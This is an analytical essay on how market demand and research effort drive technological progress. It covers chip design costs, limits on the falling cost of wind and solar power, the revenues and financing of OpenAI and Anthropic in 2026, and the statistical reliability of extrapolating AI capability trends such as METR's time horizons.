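A large market also helps because much of the cost of a new chip is the same however many a company sells. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014. At the 2014 cost, a company that sells a million chips has to recover $270 from each one, while a company that sells 100 million needs only $2.70. As costs rise, companies stop designing new chips for smaller markets first, even if customers there want them just as much.

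The 18-fold increase may make research look less productive than it was. Chip companies with growing revenue may have hired more researchers than they needed, or assigned them to goals other than fitting more components onto a chip, such as saving power. *Below the Surface* (2026) also points out that physical limits and rising costs affect Moore's law at the same time and are hard to separate. For example, heat limits a chip's speed, but expensive cooling raises that limit somewhat.

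The need for rising effort may be compatible with Benson's finding that fields with more patents do not improve faster. Benson compared different fields, whose designs may be easier or harder to improve, while Bloom and colleagues followed fields over time. A chip company and an engine company could spend the same amount and get very different results, yet both might have to spend more each year to keep improving at their own pace. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* treats effort within a field as unimportant, but even its model produces exponential growth only by assuming that inventors as a whole make more attempts as ideas accumulate.

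In the same model, the number of basic principles limits how many ideas inventors can produce, however much effort they make. If they have five principles and can use each only once in any combination, they can produce at most 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different ideas. With ten principles, the maximum is 1,023. If customers pay for twice as many attempts, inventors will exhaust the combinations sooner, and progress will stop until scientists discover a new principle. In simulations that began with five principles and added new ones slowly, the stock of ideas grew in bursts, averaging about 4% per step instead of the usual 12%.

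Medicare Part D suggests that a larger market does not always lead to more basic research. A company can't easily keep the benefits of a basic discovery to itself and may have to wait decades to sell anything based on it.

Demand can sustain progress by funding the growing effort that progress requires, but it can't make that effort succeed if the design or the underlying science leaves little room for improvement.

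### Will wind and solar power keep getting cheaper?

The cost of wind power may soon start falling more slowly while demand is still growing, because only the turbines are getting cheaper, by about 4% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines now account for about half the cost of building a wind farm. Suppose the turbines and everything else each cost $700 per kilowatt of capacity. After 25 more years of the same trends, the turbines will cost about $250 and everything else will still cost $700. The total will have fallen by about a third, but it will be falling by only about 1% a year instead of 2%, even though turbines will still be getting 4% cheaper each year.

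Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. They tested their method by forecasting the most recent years from earlier data, and the forecasts matched well. But the $35 floor depends on installation costs staying flat, and someone may yet find a cheaper way to put up a large turbine.

Some researchers expect solar power to keep getting cheaper because panels have stayed about the same size, so installers can repeat a standard job thousands of times and get better at it. This may also explain why nuclear power has not become cheaper in the same way, since a reactor is a huge construction project with many parts that depend on one another.

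However, solar power may have a bottleneck of its own. Panels are now so cheap that the rest of a solar farm can cost up to three and a half times as much. If panels cost $260 per kilowatt and everything else costs $700, free panels would make the farm only 27% cheaper. Most future savings will have to come from installation, wiring, permits and other equipment. These costs have fallen as fast as panel prices so far, but if they stop falling, the cost of solar power will also level off, no matter how many panels people buy.

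Experts have often misjudged such limits. They expected nuclear power to be much cheaper than it was, and the large models governments use to plan climate policy long overestimated the future cost of renewable energy. A forecast that a popular technology will stall is more credible if it identifies the part responsible and shows that this part has already stopped improving, as the installation costs of wind farms have.

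## How strong is the demand behind AI, and what does it pay for?

Chip companies kept Moore's law going for decades partly because growing sales let them hire more researchers every year. The leading AI developers also need growing budgets, but their spending on computers triples or quadruples every year, whereas the chip industry's research effort grew by 6% or 7% a year. How long AI keeps improving at its recent pace therefore depends a lot on who is paying and how much more they are willing to pay.

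### What customers pay

The best figures cover two American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company earned $17 billion between July and September. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but Dina (2026) collects details that other journalists obtained from documents and unnamed sources in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

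| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Compared with the previous quarter | Up 47% | Up almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. With these costs included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether revenue from customers covers the company's costs.

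On the adjusted figures, customers paid about 118% of Anthropic's costs and 48% of OpenAI's, or roughly three-quarters of their combined costs. The comparison is rough because the companies may adjust their results differently, and they also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, but OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, so the revenue gap between them is smaller than it looks.

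Most of this money clearly comes from market pull. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users in February and 1.6 million weekly users of its programming tool, Codex. By November, most of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses, according to its president. Advertising was on track to bring in only about $1 billion a year. Businesses rarely buy software for national prestige. But OpenAI's customers include start-ups, some of which may be spending their investors' money.

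Revenue has grown unusually fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

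### What investors advance

Investors have put much more money into OpenAI and Anthropic than customers have. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 and reportedly raised another $11 billion in November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO that month (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). These three deals total about $202 billion, while customers paid the two companies about $56 billion in the first nine months of the year. Much of the investors' money will pay for later years, so it covers a smaller share of current spending than this comparison suggests.

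Both companies also plan to spend heavily. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualised revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing; by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

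Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on when the payments are due. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months, about as much as Anthropic's present annualised revenue. If the other $825 billion or so were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, which fairly modest revenue growth would cover. Over five years, it would owe $165 billion a year, nearly two and a half times its present revenue, before any other costs.

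Lenders have also paid for computers before there were customers to use them. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders.

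The interest rates give some idea of how much lenders trusted future demand. Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, guaranteed most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The bulk of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion without that guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. So lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic's future customers alone for only about 13% of the money, and for the rest they wanted a guarantee from a supplier that profits when Anthropic buys more chips.

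Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, so they were right about the customers, at least at first. Funk's survey of the MIT Technology Review predictions found that many forecasts of demand for new technologies do much worse.

Suppliers also invest directly. Amazon provided $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion and Nvidia provided $30 billion, and OpenAI uses computing from both. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip company records $10 billion in sales even if no final customer has bought anything. Chip sales can therefore overstate demand for AI, and what final customers pay is a safer measure.

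### Could governments pay instead?

Governments buy AI services, but private companies own most of the computers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if governments owned all the rest, their share would have fallen from about 37% to 29%.

National rivalry is still important to politicians. About 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A government that feared falling behind might pay developers to continue if private investors lost interest, but this would be expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first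 quarter of 2026. Not all of it was for AI, but the six-month total is nearly as much as the whole Apollo programme cost, adjusted for inflation.

Unlike Apollo, then, AI is funded mainly by customers and by investors who expect more customers. The headline revenue figures don't separate government customers from private ones, so it is hard to measure how much of the demand comes from the military or other parts of government.

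### From money to better models

Demand can improve AI only if the money buys something that makes models more capable, and a large part of it buys computing power. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or almost 60% of its revenue. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

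Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Bogaart and colleagues note that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The newest chips can also do more than their raw computing power suggests. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

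Slower growth in chip sales could mean that demand is weakening or that manufacturers can't keep up with it. The evidence points mostly to limited supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) estimates that the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) the world's AI chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while the number people want grows about tenfold. These estimates are hard to compare directly, and use can't outgrow supply for long, because companies will have to raise prices or limit how much each customer gets. But Anthropic's accounts also suggest a shortage. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones.

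AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows if they take a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Others still have much of the total, so the leading developers can keep increasing their share for some time, but not indefinitely.

Developers use part of this computing power to answer customers' requests and part to create new models. Epoch AI finds that *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a margin of error from fourfold to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, for notable AI models since 2010.

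Training compute had already been growing rapidly for more than a decade by 2022, when OpenAI reportedly earned only $28 million. Customers of AI products therefore can't have started the trend, though customers of search engines and other software may have paid for a good part of it through the research budgets of large technology companies. Like the organic displays that Funk and Magee studied, AI improved quickly before it had a mass market. Customers may be needed to continue the trend now only because training has become so expensive.

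Better training techniques and data also contribute. According to Epoch AI, they reduce the computing needed to develop a model of a given quality by about a factor of three each year. If training compute also grows fivefold each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that increase comes from more computing and 40% from better methods. But better methods also depend partly on computing, because researchers need computers to test them.

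Researchers account for a smaller share of the spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company among the 2,000 that Forbes ranks across all industries. Both can easily afford to hire more people, so computing is more likely to hold them back. Coding agents, which run on computing, are also starting to do some of the researchers' work. The value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month.

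The last step, from these inputs to capability, is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored a record 174, up from the previous best of 169. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer.

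Models began to improve faster at about the time chip sales began to grow more slowly. This shows that a change in spending need not produce a similar change in capability a year later. Chips could still be important, because a chip bought in 2023 may have trained models in 2024 and 2025, and the new reasoning methods made better use of each chip.

Better capability also increases demand. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. You and Bye link the surge in 2026 to coding agents, which seem to have become good enough for many businesses when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A correlation between revenue and capability therefore can't show how much customers contribute to progress. Measuring that would require demand that didn't result from better technology, such as the wartime orders for aircraft.

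### A market like that for chips, or a boom?

According to You and Bye, AI has the same feedback loop that Thompson and Spanuth described for computer chips, and the revenue pays for more computing. Like chips, AI is also becoming much cheaper. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

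The loop lasts only if sales grow at least as fast as the spending needed for improvement. Anthropic met that condition over the past year, when its revenue grew twelvefold, while its computing costs grow fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue and computing costs both grow about threefold a year. OpenAI still loses a lot of money, but its adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third.

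AI needs faster revenue growth than chips did to keep the loop going. If the revenue of the leading AI developers triples every year, You and Bye calculate that it will be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Unless AI transforms the economy within a few years, revenue growth will have to slow, and then computing budgets can't keep tripling or quadrupling unless investors cover a growing gap between spending and revenue.

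People who see an investment boom doubt that investors will keep funding AI. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier to expect. The hyperscalers are taking a similar risk on a larger scale. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected them to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. That is about four times the annualised revenue of the whole generative AI industry in June, which Exponential View estimated at around $175 billion (cited in You and Bye). Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A data centre earns money for years, so spending should exceed revenue while an industry is growing. But companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow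 or use up their savings, and they can do only so much of either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, warned that weak returns could lead investors to cut their spending on AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown quickly since then, more than tripling between January and August. But returns depend on profit, and the record on profit is mixed. Anthropic's adjusted profit rose slightly in the third quarter, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. OpenAI's adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion in the same quarter, although its revenue rose by more than $3 billion.

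The shortage of computing is the best evidence that the AI boom has not run ahead of demand. If companies had built too many data centres, Anthropic could rent spare capacity cheaply instead of paying extra for it. But this is evidence about 2026, and most of the money Anthropic has committed is for later years. The shortage also exists at today's prices, and OpenAI's prices don't cover its costs. If OpenAI had to double them to break even, some of its customers would leave.

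If investors suddenly withdrew, AI progress would probably slow rather than stop. Anthropic's revenue already covers roughly what it spends, so it could keep training models of today's size without new investment, but it could not keep quadrupling its computing budget. OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half or earn far more from customers. Organic solar cells kept improving after Konarka's bankruptcy, but that research needed only small budgets, so it is a poor guide to AI, where two companies spend more than $30 billion in a quarter.

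### Better models or cheaper ones?

Strong sales pay for more capable models only if customers want them. Customers might decide that present models are good enough and shop for the lowest price, much as American power companies passed up more efficient plants.

The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. If a business spends $900 a month on AI and the price falls ninefold, the same work costs $100. The business will keep spending $900 only if it does nine times as much of that work or switches to a better model that costs more.

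Revenue growth suggests that many customers have switched to newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose about 4.6-fold during 2025. If they processed ten times as many tokens as the year before, in line with Emberson and Sevilla's estimate of demand, they earned a little under half as much per token. Customers who had stayed with the same level of performance would have paid at most a ninth as much per token. The calculation is crude, because the demand estimate covers the whole industry and the two companies also serve people who pay nothing. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that customers spent much of their potential savings on newer models.

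*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, provide another test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best of them matches the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was capable enough to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch AI's experiments, for about $1,000 each. If customers were happy with models half a year behind the best, many should be leaving OpenAI and Anthropic.

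Judging by revenue, most customers have stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies release many of their models for free, and the six largest have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a bad measure of how many people use a free model. A business that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers pays Z.ai nothing, and one that rents it from a cloud company may pay Z.ai very little. Some businesses may also avoid Chinese models for security reasons, or stay with OpenAI or Anthropic because they like the tools built around their models.

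Competition on price is also becoming more important. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the company's recovery to its newer models and business products, but Dina cites a Bloomberg report that also credits aggressive price cuts. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so greater use affected revenue much more than lower prices did. Some of that use may be a response to the lower prices.

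According to You and Bye, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more people would find uses for existing models. Total sales could therefore keep rising for a year or more after demand for better models had fallen. Breaking sales down by model age would reveal the fall sooner. If customers began sticking with the old model when a better, more expensive one came out, developers would have less reason to pay for the next large training run and more reason to make existing models cheaper to use.

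## How far do these datasets support extrapolating AI capability trends?

Sales can keep growing after progress stops, so forecasters can't infer from revenue how good AI models will be in 2030. Most extrapolate from past trends in capability instead. The cost histories of older technologies show how large the errors in such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely error and tested it on the 53 technologies in their dataset that had clearly improved.

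### A random walk with drift

A simple way to forecast a technology's cost is to draw a straight line through the past data on a logarithmic scale and extend it. This treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods, if they assumed that the effect of a bad year is permanent. They describe cost as a random walk with drift:

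yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and nₜ is that year's random shock. K, the yearly noise, is the typical size of these shocks.

To forecast h years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds h times the average of the last n yearly changes. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the h years, and if they are independent, their variances add up to hK². The past average is also only an estimate of the true drift. Its variance is K²/n, and since the forecaster multiplies the estimate by h, the variance grows by a factor of h². Together these give

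error variance = K² · (h + h²/n)

With seven past changes and a forecast four years ahead, the bracketed term is 4 + 16/7, or about 6.3. The typical error is the yearly noise multiplied by the square root of that term, or about 2.5 times the noise. For a forecast eight years ahead, the typical error is about 4.1 times the noise.

Real forecasts are less accurate than this. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years of data, which raises the variance by half when n is 7. Good and bad years also tend to cluster, so the shocks aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five past changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. With both corrections, the typical error four years ahead rises from 2.5 to about 4.3 times the yearly noise.

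Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for runs of good and bad years, their predicted errors matched the actual ones well, both in size and in growth over time. This let them attach probabilities to forecasts, such as a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest history they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. For most products, it is therefore better to average over the whole record than over the last few years.

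### What a time horizon measures

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits this curve to each model's results:

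p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon will complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes people four hours.

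METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

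### A forecast for 2030

These figures are enough for a rough forecast. They imply about 1.7 doublings a year until 2023, 2.0 in 2024, 2.7 in 2025 and 3.3 in 2026. If the rate was constant from 2020 to 2023, the average over seven years is about 2.1 doublings a year and the yearly noise is about 0.6 doublings. The true noise is probably larger, because a single figure for the early years averages out the variation between them.

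Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would double about 8.5 times in four years, reaching about 14,500 hours, or a little over seven years of full-time work. The table gives ranges for this projection under different assumptions about noise. If the assumptions behind a range are right, the outcome should fall within that range about two times in three.

| Assumed yearly noise | Typical error after four years | Time horizon in late 2030 |
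|---|---|---|
| 0.6 doublings, simple formula | 1.5 doublings | 2.6 to 20 years of work |
| 0.6 doublings, both corrections | 2.6 doublings | 1.2 to 44 years of work |
| 1.65 doublings, simple formula | 4.1 doublings | 5 months to 130 years of work |

The noise of 1.65 doublings comes from a pattern in the cost data. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, with noise of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, with both measured in natural logarithms. Applying this pattern to time horizons means going well beyond the data, because the fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about 1.2 times a year, while the time horizon has doubled 2.1 times a year.

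A random walk with drift assumes a constant average rate of change, but the time horizon seems to have grown faster each year since 2023. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 200 years of work by late 2030, instead of seven years. Deciding which years to average therefore matters more than choosing between 0.6 and 1.65 for the noise.

The cost data support extrapolating from the whole history, which gives the lower forecast. But progress in information technology, the technology most similar to AI, has sped up in the past. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of how well machines store, transmit and process information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. The doubling time had shortened in all six. Nagy and colleagues could reject steady exponential growth, but could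 not tell which kind of accelerating curve was right, because three kinds fitted the past about equally well. Those three gave very different forecasts when extended a few decades into the future.

### Costs and capability scores

It is risky to apply error bands from cost data to AI capability scores, because prices have a natural zero and unit and many AI scores don't. A price of zero means that something is free, and a fall from $10 to $5 is the same proportion as a fall from $2 to $1.

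A test can't measure further progress once AI models answer nearly everything correctly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale, Epoch AI's combined score, by comparing how the same models did on different tests. The scale's zero is the difficulty of one test. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. A rise from 2 to 2.55 looks like 28% growth, but adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well and make the same rise look like 5%. A percentage *improvement rate*, which is what Farmer and Lafond forecast, therefore has no meaning for these scores.

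The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues converted their scores to time horizons with an exponential formula, in which a 0.55-unit increase in score multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so progress that is linear in scores is exponential in time horizons. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, so nobody can say whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially.

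Time horizons have a natural unit, but increasing them by the same factor may not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The recent acceleration took place at horizons of several hours, so this unevenness probably doesn't explain it.

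Long tasks are also hard to time. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. This would shift the 2030 forecast up or down by about 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the slope too.

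A solar panel's price is what buyers pay, whereas test tasks only stand in for the work people want done. METR's tests mostly used tasks whose results a computer can check. Its November update added some that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on these. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

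*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time, and some staff requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam considers. Even so, an accurate forecast of test results could greatly overstate what AI will do at work.

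The closest equivalent to the cost data would be the price of a fixed level of AI performance, which has fallen extremely fast. But a forecast that today's AI will cost a hundredth as much in 2030 wouldn't show what the best model of 2030 will be able to do.

Farmer and Lafond could also score thousands of forecasts because the outcomes were already known. Forecasters of advanced AI have very few predictions with known outcomes to learn from, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The leading AI tests often become too easy within two years, which is too short to build a record of four-year forecasts.

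### An S-curve that flattened too early

Some forecasters doubt that the trend is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and estimated that the turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but found a turning point far in the future.

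The S-curve fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve puts an early model's horizon at one minute instead of six seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds almost nothing to the error in minutes. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they scored both curves on the data they had used to fit them.

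Their second, more detailed model treats a system's ability as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from step-by-step reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. While basic ability flattens, reasoning rises steeply, so the product can look like one continuous exponential. The estimated turning points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast was nearly the same as METR's trend until July 2026 and then levelled off.

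Later models soon exceeded the simple S-curve. Such a curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point, so under it the horizon could at most have doubled after June 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours, eight times the figure for Opus 4.5. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but that change would have to account for at least a factor of four for the curve to hold.

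The evidence against the two-part model is weaker. It predicted that progress would level off after mid-2026, and METR still found no break in the trend in November, but only a few months had passed. Ge and colleagues also said that a new breakthrough could keep growth exponential. That is reasonable, but any further progress could then be attributed to a breakthrough, so the model is hard to test unless someone says in advance what would count as one.

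Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data were compatible with a plateau, which was true at the time. They did not claim to have a reliable forecast. They made a common mistake, which Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares to official forecasts that predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it continued. These examples all come from people who expected a trend to end too soon, but others have made the opposite mistake, such as those who expected astronauts on Mars by the 1980s.

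Forecasters who did extend the trend were also too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra gave 24 hours as the most likely horizon for the end of the year, and only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The horizon reached roughly 40 hours with more than a month left in the year.

### Lindy's law

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, making it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two more years.

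This estimate comes from assuming that today is a random moment in a trend that lasts L years in total. The fraction of the trend that has already passed, 7/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within two years only if L is less than 9, which means that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

More generally, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. The chance is one half when x equals T, so the rule gives a median of seven more years for AI. The mean is infinite because the formula allows a few trends to last extremely long.

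The rule is easy to apply, but the answer depends on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth of *training compute*, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Models trained to reason, late 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

All four dates are defensible. The AI Impacts histories don't narrow the range much either, because the periods of progress they record lasted 20 years on average and as long as 78 years.

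The assumption that today is a random moment is also doubtful, because people become interested in a trend's future when it is doing something remarkable, which may be more likely at some stages than at others. The rule also predicts only when a trend will change, not how. An acceleration counts as a change just as a slowdown does, so someone could argue that the seven-month doubling trend METR described in 2025 has already ended.

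### Tying progress to computing power

Anyone who knows something about the causes of AI progress should be able to do better than Lindy's law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computing power is the main cause. Developers use some of it to train models and some for experiments that lead to better training methods. In simplified form, their result is

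growth of horizon = γ · (g_C + r · g_E)

Here g_C and g_E are the growth rates of the computing used for training and for experiments. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training, and r measures how much faster methods improve when the computing used for experiments grows faster. If both kinds of computing grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving it would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 14.

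Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The log of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of training compute, and one common slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. Growth levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because they had too little training data for their size. Two families are not much evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, and the test doesn't cover how experiments affect methods.

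They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, models would reach a 50% success rate in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

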